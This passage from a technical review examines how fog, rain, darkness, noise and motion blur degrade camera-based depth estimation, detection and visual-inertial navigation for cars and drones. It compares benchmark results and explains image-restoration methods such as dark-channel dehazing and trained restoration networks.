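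Other researchers treat the problem as established. *RoSe* (2025) leaves real rain and fog scenes out of its training video for this reason, and *ER-LoRA* (Yan, Zhang and Tan, 2025) identifies the broken assumption as a main obstacle to learning depth in bad weather.

Supervised training on lidar distances avoids the assumption, but in rain the lidar labels are wrong, and Gasperini and colleagues found that networks learn to reproduce the errors. Lidar errors also distort the tests, since even a perfect depth map would not get a perfect score in rain when the lidar depth used as ground truth contains reflections.

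### The fog-chamber benchmark

Walz, Ramazzina and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured the true depth of a test scene in clear air. They placed cars, mannequins and lost cargo in a 200 m by 15 m hall at the Japan Automobile Research Institute. A surveying laser scanner recorded about 157 million points in each five-minute scan, with a range accuracy of about 3 mm at 200 m. The team merged scans from several positions, aligned a test car's sensors with the merged scan, and then filled the hall with fog or rain. Because nothing in the scene moved, the clear-air scan gives the true depth for every later image.

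The team took measurements at seven fog densities, holding visibility steady at 20, 40, 60 and 80 m and measuring at 100, 150 and 200 m as the fog cleared. Sprinklers produced rain of 30, 50 and 80 mm per hour. The team turned ceiling lamps on to simulate day and off to simulate night. The set contains 660 samples.

The car carried the ordinary colour pair from the matching example above, a second pair 76 cm apart with RCCB sensors, a lidar and a pair of gated cameras. RCCB sensors replace the green filters with clear ones to collect more light. A gated camera sends out an infrared flash and opens its shutter a moment later, after the light reflected by nearby fog has returned. The team ran one leading network of each kind and scored each on all distances from 0 to 200 m together. The table gives the mean absolute error in metres by day and, in fog, the share of pixels whose estimate was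 within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| Input | Clear | Rain | Fog | Within 1.25 in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour camera | 13.1 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 37% |
| One RCCB camera | 6.0 | 13.9 | 12.8 | 74% |
| Colour stereo | 5.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 72% |
| RCCB stereo | 4.6 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 72% |
| Lidar and colour camera | 2.8 | 11.3 | 36.1 | 32% |
| Lidar and RCCB camera | 3.0 | 12.3 | 37.5 | 30% |
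| Gated stereo | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 93% |
| Gated and RCCB stereo | 1.7 | 3.2 | 14.1 | 75% |

Depth completion went from one of the best methods in clear air to the worst in fog, with an error 13 times as large, and it deteriorated even in light fog. Night made little difference to it because lidar emits its own light. Stereo held up well until visibility became very low, according to Walz and colleagues, and rain hurt it less than fog did. Adding the RCCB image to the gated pair helped in clear air, but below 40 m visibility the fogged RCCB image made the combination less accurate.

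The paper's conclusion that stereo is much steadier than the alternatives holds against lidar completion but is less clear against a single camera. Averaged over the seven fog densities, the error was 12.8 m with one RCCB camera and 15.2 m with two. At a visibility of 40 m, an object 100 m away keeps less than a thousandth of its contrast, so stereo has nothing to match there. A monocular network can still estimate depth from the usual layout of a scene, and these networks were trained partly on images from a fog chamber. Such estimates may be good in a straight hall and poor on an unfamiliar road. Because the networks had seen fog in training, a model trained only on clear images might lose more than these figures show.

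Even in clear air, the single-camera networks lost cars and pedestrians at the far end of the hall. In rain, ordinary stereo lost detail at long range, while both gated methods still gave accurate depth for the most distant figures. In fog, the gated cameras showed a pallet at the far end that was invisible in the colour and RCCB images. Reflections on the wet floor also made single-camera depth less accurate, especially at night.

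*Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios* (2019), a weather-chamber test, also found that fog and rain affected stereo depth less than single-camera depth, lidar or depth completion, but its scenes reached only 30 m.

### RoboDepth and the general depth models

Weather-chamber tests cover only fog, rain and darkness. *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad benchmark of monocular depth estimation on degraded images. It applied 18 corruptions at five strengths to the KITTI test images, producing 62,730 pictures, and included a similar indoor set. The corruptions include fog, snow, darkness, four kinds of blur, noise and pixelation, but not rain, and they are never combined. The benchmark tested 42 networks trained on clean images. Its error score is the average of AbsRel and the share of pixels whose predicted depth is off by more than a factor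 of 1.25, so a perfect score is 0.

Monodepth2's error rose from 0.119 on clean images to 0.145 with pixelation, 0.155 in fog, 0.216 with motion blur, 0.384 with Gaussian noise and 0.511 in snow. MonoViT, a transformer, had an error of 0.099 on clean images, 0.116 in fog and 0.275 in snow. As in segmentation, performance on clean images predicted robustness poorly. DIFFNet had a lower error than Monodepth2 on clean images (0.102 against 0.119) but a higher one with defocus blur (0.513 against 0.244). Networks with more parameters tended to be less robust, which Kong and colleagues attribute to closer tuning to clean images.

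They also redrew the KITTI images in 12 styles that alter texture, such as oil painting and sketch. Most networks did worse on these than on the corrupted images, which supports the idea that monocular networks depend heavily on texture, the cue that noise and blur destroy first.

Since 2023, researchers have moved to general depth models, which are large networks trained on mixed image collections and used on new scenes without retraining. The best known are the Depth Anything models, which were trained on about 63 million images. *OpenDepth* (Zhang, Li and Yang, 2026) compares the AbsRel scores of several general models on four of RoboDepth's corruptions. DynaDepth, in the first row, is an older network trained on KITTI, and OpenDepth is the paper's own model, adapted from an image-editing network.

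| Model | Clean KITTI | Darkness | Snow | Motion blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaDepth | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.338 | 0.234 | 0.274 |
| DepthPro | 0.068 | 0.145 | 0.197 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 0.083 | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.157 |
| OpenDepth | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.118 | 0.141 |

Depth Anything V2 is hardly better than DynaDepth on clean images, but its error in snow is a third as large. Broad training data has made depth estimation considerably more robust, but noise still nearly doubles the error of Depth Anything V2 and more than doubles that of OpenDepth.

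Sun, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything at Any Condition*, used a simpler test, in which the model identifies which of two marked points is closer to the camera. Depth Anything V2 was correct on 95.2% of the pairs in clean images, 92.2% with synthetic fog, 91.0% in darkness, 88.0% with snow and 86.2% with blur. Blur nearly tripled the error rate. Their version of the model, trained further on degraded images, reached 88.0% with blur.

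Results on real weather are harder to interpret. On DrivingStereo, a Chinese driving dataset with separate sets for each kind of weather, Zhang and colleagues report that Depth Anything V2 has an AbsRel of 0.151 under cloud, 0.125 in rain and 0.103 in fog, so its error was lowest in fog. Two earlier papers partly explain this. *WeatherDepth* (2023) describes the dataset's fog as relatively light, and *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) describes both its fog and its rain that way. The cloudy scenes may also contain streets where depth is harder to estimate. Similarly, in *The ADUULM-360 Dataset* (2024), networks trained on good-weather video did better in light bad weather than in good weather, though heavier bad weather raised their errors.

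The loss is clearer in the dark. Depth Anything V2 had an error of 0.200 on night scenes from nuScenes and 0.239 on night scenes from Oxford. OpenDepth had lower errors of 0.145 and 0.170, but these were still well above its error on clean images. *Diffusion Models for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) also found that Depth Anything and three other general models did well on clear days in nuScenes and much worse at night and on rainy days.

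For all their scores, Zhang and colleagues stretch and shift each predicted depth map to fit the true one as closely as possible before measuring the error. A model that places everything 30% too close can therefore score perfectly, but a moving car has no true depth map to correct its estimate with.

### Metric depth in real weather

Khalefa, Souza and El-Sheimy (July 2026), in *Evaluation of Metric Monocular Depth Estimation Models Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, did not apply that rule and scored the models' distance estimates directly in metres. The study compares three models on 500 DrivingStereo images for each of four kinds of weather. Depth Anything estimates relative depth, and its developers adapted it to metres with KITTI. PackNet-SfM was trained on video, using the car's speed to set the scale. UniDepth v2 is a general model that also accounts for the camera's focal length.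 Each cell gives the mean AbsRel and the mean share of pixels within a factor of 1.25.

| Model | Sunny | Cloudy | Foggy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything | 0.23 / 25% | 0.25 / 17% | 0.28 / 6% | 0.31 / 6% |
| PackNet-SfM | 0.28 / 15% | 0.30 / 13% | 0.31 / 9% | 0.33 / 11% |
| UniDepth v2 | 0.09 / 96% | 0.10 / 97% | 0.10 / 97% | 0.11 / 94% |

UniDepth v2 was trained on DrivingStereo, so its row shows performance on a familiar camera and familiar roads. *Beyond Visual Ambiguity* (2026) excludes the Metric3D family from its DrivingStereo tests because those models were trained on it too. Comparing UniDepth v2 with the other two models is therefore unfair, but the changes along each row are still informative. From sun to rain, error rose by about a third for Depth Anything and about a fifth for UniDepth v2.

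An error mostly in scale would explain why Depth Anything's percentages are so low when its average error is 23 to 31%. When a model places a whole scene 28% too close, every pixel is off by a factor of 1.39 and fails the test, even if the shapes are right. Zhang and colleagues' figures support this explanation. After fitting the scale of each image, they report an AbsRel of 0.133 in rain and 0.098 in fog for a small version of the first Depth Anything model on the same dataset, less than half the errors in the table. The unfamiliar camera probably added more error here than the weather, which was mild.

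Khalefa and colleagues also broke down UniDepth v2's error by distance. Under cloud, AbsRel rose from 0.079 within 10 m to 0.145 between 70 and 80 m, and the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 99% to 79%. Accuracy also fell with distance in the other kinds of weather. Errors were slightly larger in the corners of the image than in the centre. The error varied widely between images, and averaged 25% in the worst cloudy image.

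### What a depth error means for braking

Suppose a car drives at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) on a wet road towards a broken-down lorry. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 m/s², it travels 22.2 m before braking and 49.3 m while braking, so it needs about 71.5 m to stop. The software adds a 5 m margin and orders full braking when the estimated distance falls to 77 m.

If the depth network overestimates the distance by 14.5%, the average error of UniDepth v2 at that range under cloud, the lorry is really 77 / 1.145 = 67 m away when the estimate falls to 77 m. That is over 4 m less than the car needs to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 24 km/h. With an overestimate of 31%, the average error of Depth Anything in rain, the true distance is 59 m and the impact speed is about 41 km/h. The estimate will improve as the lorry gets closer, but the car will already be braking as hard as the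 road allows.

Underestimating distance is less dangerous than overestimating it, but still a problem. If a network's distance estimates are all 31% too short, the car brakes hard at 112 m, and it may also do so for vehicles that pose no threat, with traffic close behind.

The problem shrinks quickly at lower speeds. At 50 km/h on the same wet road, the car needs 33 m to stop and brakes when it estimates that the lorry is 38 m away. If that estimate is 14.5% too high, the car stops about 20 cm from the lorry.

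## Why drones face different problems from cars

A car that can't trust its cameras can brake to a stop, but a multicopter, the usual type of small drone, stays up only while its motors run. It steers by tilting, so it needs a constant estimate of its tilt and speed even to hover. It also has no lane or kerb to follow when the view gets worse. Landing takes good perception too, because the drone must first find a patch of ground free of people, traffic and water. *MESSI* (2025) was designed with emergency landing in mind and provides labeled images of a dense city from a downward-looking camera.

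Extra weight and power use shorten a drone's flight, so it may not be able to carry sensors and computers that fit easily in a car. The A2RL Drone Racing Challenge of 2025, a contest for self-flying drones, allowed each aircraft only one colour camera, an inertial sensor and a light computer. Novák, Petrlík and colleagues, whose team reached the final four out of 210, switched off the software module that corrects the drone's position when it recognises a place it has already passed, partly to save processing (*Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems*, 2026). Computing delay matters too, since a drone flying at 10 m/s covers a metre in 100 ms.

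### Motion blur in the air

Two kinds of movement blur a drone's images. The first is flight past the scene, and the earlier blur formula applies to it. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s, 10 m above the ground, with a camera that points straight down, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 ms. The ground moves 10 cm during the exposure, so the smear is 0.1 × 1,000 / 10 = 10 pixels. At a height of 100 m, the smear would be only 1 pixel.

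The second is rotation, which smears near and distant objects equally, so climbing doesn't reduce the blur. Near the centre of the image, the smear is the angle turned during the exposure, in radians, times the focal length. A drone turning at 100 degrees per second rotates by 1 degree (0.0175 radians) in a 10 ms exposure, which smears the image by about 17 pixels. A car turning at a junction at 20 degrees per second would get a smear of only 3 or 4 pixels with the same camera and exposure.

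Vibration adds a smaller but more persistent blur. A propeller spinning at 6,000 revolutions per minute turns once every 10 ms. If it rocks the camera by a tenth of a degree each way, every point in the image smears over about 3.5 pixels. A motorised mount called a gimbal can hold the main camera steady, but small drones often have their navigation cameras fixed to the frame.

### Small objects and long paths through haze

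From straight above, a person appears as a head and shoulders about half a metre across. With the same focal length, that is 25 pixels from a height of 20 m, 10 pixels from 50 m and 6 pixels from 80 m. Other aircraft are even harder to detect. A drone 40 cm wide covers 2 pixels at 200 m, and in haze it is almost the same brightness as the sky. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) points out that the main datasets for tracking drones contain footage recorded from the ground in clear weather only. In the synthetic fog of Pouladi and colleagues, the main effect was that detectors missed more drones.

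In fog, a car's camera still has a fairly clear view of the road just ahead, but a drone's camera may have nothing in view close enough to see clearly. When visibility is 150 m, an object 20 m in front of a car keeps 67% of its contrast. Seen from a drone 80 m up with its camera pointing straight down, objects on the ground keep 20%. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizon, the line of sight to the ground is 160 m long, and only 4% of the contrast remains. These figures assume uniform fog. Real fog often lies in a layer near the ground, so a drone may look through less of it than its height suggests, or fly down into it while landing.

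### How a drone estimates its own position

Outdoors, a drone can usually get its position from satellites. Indoors, under bridges, between tall buildings or where the signal is jammed, it has to work out its own movement, usually with visual-inertial odometry (VIO).

The inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation several hundred times per second. Adding up the accelerations gives speed, and adding up the speeds gives position, but small errors grow quickly. If the drone's estimate of its tilt is wrong by 1 degree, the software counts part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of 0.17 m/s². The position estimate is then off by 9 cm after 1 second and 8.6 m after 10 seconds.

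The camera limits these errors. The software picks out corners, which are small spots where brightness changes in two directions, and finds each one again in the next frame. The forest drone in *Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025) follows up to 150 corners, at least 40 pixels apart. How the corners shift between frames shows how the camera turned and moved. The software then looks for the path, speeds and sensor errors that best fit both the corners and the inertial measurements over the last few frames. Each new position estimate builds on the previous one, so the remaining errors accumulate, which engineers call drift.

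Blur turns a corner into a line, as *Perception-aware receding horizon trajectory planning for multicopters with visual-inertial odometry* (2022) describes, so the software can no longer tell where along the line the point lies. If every position on a 10-pixel line is equally likely, the typical error is about 3 pixels, while software can usually place a sharp corner to within a pixel. Fog and smoke weaken the brightness changes that define a corner, by different amounts in different parts of the image. According to *Visual-Thermal Landmarks and Inertial Fusion for Navigation in Degraded Visual Environments* (2019), this can lead the software to match the wrong points, which may be worse than finding no match, because a false match pulls the estimate in the wrong direction.

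*Fast Motion Deblurring for Feature Detection and Matching Using Inertial Measurements* (2018) gives an idea of how many points blur removes. A standard method reconstructed 5,888 points from a partly blurred 150-frame video. Using inertial measurements to undo the blur around each point increased the total to 10,620.

### How far the estimate drifts

Novák and colleagues measured drift by flying a drone for two laps of an outdoor track with five gates, at up to 10 m/s, while a precise satellite receiver recorded its true position. The VIO estimate drifted soon after the start, with a root mean square error (an average that gives large errors extra weight) of 16.7 m and a worst error of 26.9 m. The gates have openings 1.5 m wide, so the drone could not have finished the course on this estimate. When the team corrected the estimate with camera sightings of the gates, whose positions they knew,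 the error fell to 0.54 m. They associate drift with fast flight and heavy blur, but the experiment doesn't separate blur from other causes, such as sensor noise and delay.

Two other papers disagree about how much drift blur causes. *Event-based Visual Inertial Velometer* (2023) attributes most of the drift of a common VIO program in recordings of abrupt motion to inaccurate point tracking in blurred images. In the most blurred recording, the inertial sensor alone gave better speed estimates than the methods using ordinary images. *CUAHN-VIO* (2022) argues that losing points to blur need not cause drift, because a simple contrast adjustment recovers many of them and good software partly makes up for the rest, but its tests had no long periods of continuous blur. The two findings are compatible if the inertial sensor can make up for a short gap in tracking but not a long one, as the growth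 of the tilt error would suggest.

In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) tested a drone that dropped markers on the ground or marked bare walls when it had too few visual points to track. In corridor flights, the complete system reduced position error by about 35% compared with ordinary visual-inertial odometry (VIO). The corridors were difficult because they lacked texture, not because of bad weather, and the team flew only five runs per configuration.

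A position estimate may also fail suddenly. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) added darkness and fog to a driving video and ran ORB-SLAM3, a program that locates the camera by matching corners while it builds a map. The error was 0.30 m at a visibility of 24 m and 28.3 m at a visibility of 21 m. (The paper defines visibility by a 2% contrast limit, so these distances are about 18 and 16 m by the WMO's definition.) The program also failed abruptly in rain. It could track corners for about 8 frames both in clear weather and in rain of 50 mm per hour, but at 200 mm per hour matching failed completely. The test used a car's stereo cameras without an inertial sensor, so the limits for a drone will differ. A drone approaching such a limit may get little warning from its position error, which is still small just before the failure.

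### Benchmarks from the drone's point of view

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*, applied 18 corruptions at three strengths to 193 drone videos and tested 12 trackers on them. A tracker receives a box around an object in the first frame and follows that object through the video. Success is the share of frames in which the tracker's box overlaps the true one by more than a threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. The table shows the average fall in success relative to the clean videos.

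| Corruption | Fall in success |
|---|---|
| Rain | 3.3% |
| Defocus blur | 13.8% |
| Motion blur | 18.2% |
| Fog | 18.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.3% |
| Rain and defocus | 19.1% |
| Rain and noise | 39.1% |
| Rain, defocus and noise | 51.3% |
| Zoom blur | 68.0% |

Rain and noise together reduce tracking performance by far more than the 24% total of their separate losses. A drone flying through a shower in the dark would face both. The small loss from rain alone is less informative, because the rain strengths are arbitrary and not tied to millimetres per hour. Zoom blur moves in and out during each video, so it probably also changes the target's apparent size, which would explain part of the loss. OSTrack was the best tracker on both clean and corrupted videos, though its success fell from 69.3 to 56.0. In fog alone, the weakest tracker lost over a third of its success.

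The main benchmark for detection in haze is *HazyDet* by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024). It has 11,000 clear drone images with synthetic haze added and 600 drone photographs taken in real fog over towns, countryside and coast, with about 383,000 labeled cars, trucks and buses. More than 60% of the labeled vehicles in the synthetic test set each cover less than a thousandth of the image. The synthetic haze uses the standard formula with β centred on 0.045, which would mean a visibility of about 67 m if the estimated depths were true metres.

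The team trained most of the detectors on synthetic haze and then fine-tuned them on 400 of the real photographs. They tested on 2,000 synthetic images and the remaining 200 real ones. Among the 19 existing detectors, Cascade R-CNN had the highest mAP, 51.6 on synthetic haze and 37.2 on real haze. The team's own detector, which also estimates depth to judge how thick the haze is in each part of the image, scored 52.0 and 38.7.

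Fine-tuning on those 400 photographs affected scores far more than the choice between the leading detectors. It raised the detector VFNet's score on real haze from 25.6 to 35.6, so synthetic haze was a poor substitute, though some of the gain may come from learning the cameras and places in the real set. The main results include no scores on clear images, so they show how detectors compare in haze but not how much haze lowers their scores.

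Feng and colleagues also tested removing haze from the images before running the detector. Faster R-CNN, trained only on clear drone images, scored 21.5 on real haze. Nine dehazing methods changed that score by −1.9 to +2.7 points, while training the same detector on hazy images instead raised it to 33.4. All the detectors ran on a desktop graphics card that can draw about 350 W, more than a small camera drone needs to hover, so the reported speeds of 40 to 70 images per second do not apply to a drone.

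*FlyAwareV2* (Barbato, Caligiuri and Zanuttigh, 2025) covers segmentation by day, at night, in rain and in fog. Its dataset combines 288,000 frames, rendered in a driving simulator from heights of 20, 50 and 80 m, with about 2,000 real drone images. Most of the real images were taken in clear daylight. The team added the weather by computer because they considered it impractical to fly a drone in heavy rain or dense fog. The table gives the mIoU of a small network, suited to limited hardware, trained on rendered images from either clear days or all four conditions. The rendered test uses 28 classes and the real test uses 5, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

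| Test images | Training | Day | Night | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | clear day | 57.9 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 1.9 |
| Rendered | all conditions | 51.7 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 39.8 |
| Real, with added weather | clear day | 48.7 | 21.3 | 37.6 | 12.9 |
| Real, with added weather | all conditions | 49.7 | 23.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 |

This network's performance falls much further in fog than that of the car networks on Foggy Cityscapes, but the aerial view should not be blamed for the whole drop. The network is small and was trained only on rendered images, which makes it more likely to rely on details specific to one kind of weather.

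A change in camera height is itself a domain shift. A network trained on rendered images from 20 m scored 48.6 at that height but only 10.7 at 80 m. Training on images from all three heights tested gave scores between 40.5 and 42.9 at each height. A drone may pass through this whole range in a minute, whereas a car's camera stays at a fixed height.

Depth estimation from drones has barely been tested in bad weather. The *FlyAwareV2* depth maps for real images are predicted by another neural network, so they can't serve as a true reference. The images in the *DAPM* (2026) depth dataset are simulated, all in clear weather. *AerialMetric* (2026), a large benchmark for depth in metres, includes little extreme weather and lists this as a gap to fill.

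### What manuals and regulators say about visibility

Drone makers mostly deal with bad weather by advising against flight. The user manual for DJI's Mavic 3 camera drone tells pilots not to fly in rain, snow or fog. It also warns that the drone's camera-based obstacle sensing needs adequate light and surfaces with a visible pattern, both of which stereo matching requires.

In the United States, the federal rules for small commercial drones (Part 107) require the pilot to keep the drone in sight and visibility from the control station to be at least 3 statute miles (4.8 km). In the European Union, the standard scenario for flights beyond the pilot's sight requires visibility of more than 5 km. When visibility is 4.8 km, the air reduces contrast by only about 10% over a slanted path of 160 m. A drone flown under these rules should therefore never encounter fog as thick as that in the benchmarks,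 unless it has a waiver or flies into a local patch. The limits do not prevent motion blur, and they do little to keep drops off the lens.

Flights beyond the pilot's sight weaken this protection, because the view from the control station no longer shows the air around the drone. US operators currently need special permission for such flights. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make them routine, and Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects it to change emergency response, inspection and deliveries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the proposal in August 2025 and had until December 7, 2026 to issue the final version (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). It missed that deadline, and the rule was still under federal review on December 8 (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

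Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, but not when they are arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, or flying over the most densely populated areas. In those cases, a drone might have to detect an aircraft that sends out no signal, and its camera would have to pick out a few pixels against the sky.

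## The case for restoring the image first

Networks trained on clean images lose much of their accuracy on images that still contain the information they need, but in a form absent from their training data. One remedy, called preprocessing, is to restore each image before passing it to the unchanged network.

A driver-assistance system may use separate networks to find lane lines, detect objects and estimate distances. Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique (2024), in *Robust ADAS*, argue that training each of them to handle fog, rain and snow takes too much time and computing, whereas a single network that restores the image first can serve them all, including open-source networks that other people trained. Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, make the same case for raindrops on the lens. They also expect a network that only removes drops to handle rain better than a segmentation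 network that has to learn to handle rain as well as segment the image.

A restoration network can also be trained without labels, because it can learn from a degraded image and its clean original. To train a perception network on bad weather, people usually have to collect bad-weather images and mark every object in them. Annotation took 3.3 hours per image for the ACDC dataset. Images of extreme weather are also hard to collect because, as Shahzad and colleagues point out, driving in it is dangerous.

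Hasegawa and Katano (2026), in *PERSTAT*, add that restoring the image can reduce the cost of approval. A carmaker that retrains a perception network must repeat its safety tests and know in advance which degradations to train for. A restorer leaves the tested network unchanged. If it also passes clear frames through unchanged, as their denoising program does, the vehicle behaves on a clear day exactly as it did in its tests. The saving is only partial, since someone must still test the restorer and the network together in bad weather.

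People can also look at a restored image. An engineer can compare it with the raw frame, and Shahzad and colleagues want to show it to the driver, who otherwise sees only fog through the windscreen when the car gives a warning.

### Inverting the haze formula

Because haze follows a known formula, I = J·t + A(1 − t), a program can solve it for the clear-air brightness:

J = (I − A)/t + A

In the earlier fog example, the airlight A was 200 and the transmission t at 50 m was 0.223. The camera recorded 164 for the coat and 182 for the wall. The inversion gives about 39 and 119, close to the true values of 40 and 120.

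The camera measures only I, however. Each pixel gives three equations, one per colour, with four unknowns: the three clear-air colours and t. A is also unknown, although one value serves the whole image. *Single Image Haze Removal Using Dark Channel Prior*, by He, Sun and Tang, adds a constraint based on outdoor photographs. In clear air, almost any small patch without sky contains at least one pixel that is nearly black in at least one colour. That pixel may belong to a shadow, a dark object or a strongly coloured one, such as a red car, which reflects little blue light. The paper calls the lowest value in the patch, over all its pixels and all three colours, the dark channel. In 5,000 haze-free photographs, about 75% of the dark-channel values were zero and 90% were below 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

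Haze raises these values. If the darkest pixel in a patch would be 0 in clear air, everything the camera records there is airlight, which amounts to A(1 − t). Dividing by A and rearranging gives the transmission:

t = 1 − (darkest recorded value)/A

If a black shadow lies beside the pedestrian in the example, the camera records it as about 155. The estimate is then 1 − 155/200, or about 0.22, which is correct.

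The method has four steps. First, the program takes A from the haziest part of the picture, where the dark channel is brightest. Second, it estimates t for patches of 15 by 15 pixels. Third, it adjusts the map of t to follow the outlines of objects. Without this step, a halo would appear around a near car, because a patch that covers both the car and the distant road behind it has no single transmission. Finally, it inverts the formula at each pixel, using 0.1 wherever t is smaller. He and colleagues also leave about 5% of the estimated haze in place, because distant scenery looks unnatural without any haze.

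The assumption fails for white and pale grey objects. Suppose a white van 10 m ahead in the same fog has a recorded brightness of 190 in all three colours. Because the darkest value on its side is 190, the method estimates t at 0.05, although the true value at 10 m is 0.74. Even with t raised to the floor of 0.1, the restored van has a brightness of 100, a mid-grey, instead of about 187. He and colleagues show the same error on white marble.

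Sky has no dark pixels either. Its colour in haze is close to A, so the method estimates a transmission near 0, which He and colleagues regard as correct because the sky is infinitely far away. But the program then divides by the transmission. With the floor of 0.1, this multiplies sensor noise by 10, as *Multi-Scale Single Image Dehazing Using Laplacian and Gaussian Pyramids* (2021) derives. *Single image dehazing via combining the prior knowledge and CNNs* (2021) shows the resulting noise and distorted colour in the sky and in dense haze. This affects drones that search the sky for other aircraft.

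### What inversion does to noise

The same multiplication happens, less severely, wherever there is haze. The formula divides the noise in I by t, so at a transmission of 0.22 the noise becomes about 4.5 times as large. If the sensor's noise is 2 brightness levels, the restored image has noise of 9. The difference between the coat and the wall grows by the same factor, from 18 levels to 80, so the pedestrian stands out from the noise exactly as much as before.

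The inversion therefore adds no information. It gives the image the contrast of the clean images the network was trained on, but it also makes the image grainy, which the training images may not have been. In the comparison of 19 degradations by Wang and colleagues, noise was one of the most harmful. *PhysDNet* (2026), which presents a dehazing network, confirmed the relation on 300 driving images with known noise, where the squared error grew in proportion to 1/t² over a hundredfold range.

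*Dense Scattering Layer Removal* (2013) points out that noise grows more than tenfold where the transmission t is below 0.1. Even a noiseless sensor would have errors to amplify, because the camera rounds brightness to whole numbers. At 100 m in the example fog, t is 0.05, so a rounding error of half a level becomes an error of 10 levels. The floor on t limits this amplification but leaves the haze in place over the distant road, where the vehicle most needs help.

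### Networks trained on pairs

Most newer restorers are neural networks that learn the reversal from examples. Researchers degrade a clean image by computer and run the network on the result. A training program adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its output and the clean original, and repeats this over millions of image patches. The network never has to estimate t or A. It learns whatever rule brings degraded patches closest to their originals, which can include smoothing noise and recognising a white van.

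*Simple Baselines for Image Restoration* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2022) introduced NAFNet, a widely used restoration network. In its U-shaped design, one half shrinks the image in stages, so that each point summarises a larger area, and the other half enlarges it again, while direct links carry fine detail across. The team started with a plain network and kept only the parts that improved its score. On GoPro, a deblurring dataset made by averaging successive frames of high-speed video, NAFNet reached a PSNR of 33.69 decibels (dB), which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 brightness levels out of 255. The previous best network scored 0.38 dB less and needed about 12 times as much computation.

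Restormer is a transformer that compares the network's channels rather than positions in the image, as Chen and colleagues explain. A channel is a map of one learned feature, such as a certain kind of edge, over the whole image. With 200 channels there are only 40,000 comparisons, and each still draws on the whole image. An ordinary transformer compares every position with every other, which would take about 2 trillion comparisons for an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels.

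DehazeFormer is a transformer that removes haze. According to Galshetwar and colleagues, it has a modified normalisation, activation function and method of combining information from different parts of the image. On synthetic fog, *PhysDNet* reports a PSNR of 33.4 dB for a small DehazeFormer and 17.6 dB for the dark channel prior, which correspond to typical pixel errors of 5 and 34 brightness levels. The test images were near-infrared and had no colour, which is one of the cues the dark channel prior uses.

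The weak point of this approach is that nearly all the haze in the training pairs comes from the standard formula. Galshetwar and colleagues warn that this limits how well such networks work on real haze. *PhysDNet* reports that DEA-Net, a dehazing network, scored 33.7 dB on synthetic fog and 19.2 dB on photographs of real outdoor haze. Those photographs were also in colour, while the training images were infrared, so the change from synthetic to real haze doesn't explain the whole drop.

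Blur and low resolution suit training on pairs better, because their effects are easier to imitate. Motion blur replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours along a line. If the line is 7.5 pixels long, as in the earlier motorcycle example, a pattern of stripes that repeats every 7.5 pixels along it averages out to flat grey and can't be calculated back from the blurred image. Coarser patterns survive with less contrast, and amplifying them also amplifies the noise, much as in haze. A deblurring network amplifies selectively and fills in the lost stripes based on what sharp images usually contain. It must also estimate the length and direction of the blur separately for each part of the image, since the motorcycle and the road behind it blur differently.

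Super-resolution computes a larger, sharper image from a small one. Researchers make training pairs by shrinking sharp images and matching each small copy with its original. When the width and height are halved, each new pixel is the average of four old ones. Many combinations of four values have the same average, so the network estimates the most likely one based on its training images. Enlarging a pedestrian from 8.5 to 17 pixels tall may help a detector that works on cells 8 pixels across, because the person then spans about two cells instead of one.

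### One model for several degradations

A vehicle with separate networks for haze, rain and snow has to choose which one to run, even when a downpour produces both haze and rain streaks. All-in-one models handle several degradations with one network. Early versions had a separate input branch for each kind of weather and needed the weather type to be specified. TransWeather (2022) uses the same weights for all weather types and infers the type from the image.

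These models need all their training data at the start, and training them on a new kind of weather later can make them worse at the earlier kinds. In *Continual All-in-One Adverse Weather Removal with Knowledge Replay*, Cheng, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained a network on haze, then rain, then snow. After the snow stage, its PSNR on haze was 16.2 dB, compared with 31.4 dB for a network trained only on haze. Their method stores 500 old images, less than 1% of the data. While the network learns about snow, its output on the stored hazy and rainy images has to match what its previous version produced. With further constraints on its internal features, the network kept 31.0 dB on haze and 28.5 dB on rain, which is about 1 dB below a network trained only on rain. It still left some haze in scenes that combined rain, haze and snow.

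An all-in-one model covers only the degradations in its training data. Hasegawa and Katano address this for sensor noise, which can change suddenly when a car enters a tunnel. Their program needs no training. It keeps the 13 latest frames and compares the fine detail in the current frame with that in the earlier clean ones. Road texture appears in both, so any excess must be noise, and the program removes about that much. They tested it against 16 other methods on five kinds of noise at three strengths. In its worst case it was 8.2 dB behind the best method for that condition, while every other method was at least 10.5 dB behind in its own worst case. When a driving model and a detector used the cleaned images, the program preserved the most decisions and detections on average over two kinds of noise. For Gaussian noise, the more common of the two, most of the trained networks preserved more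 detections.

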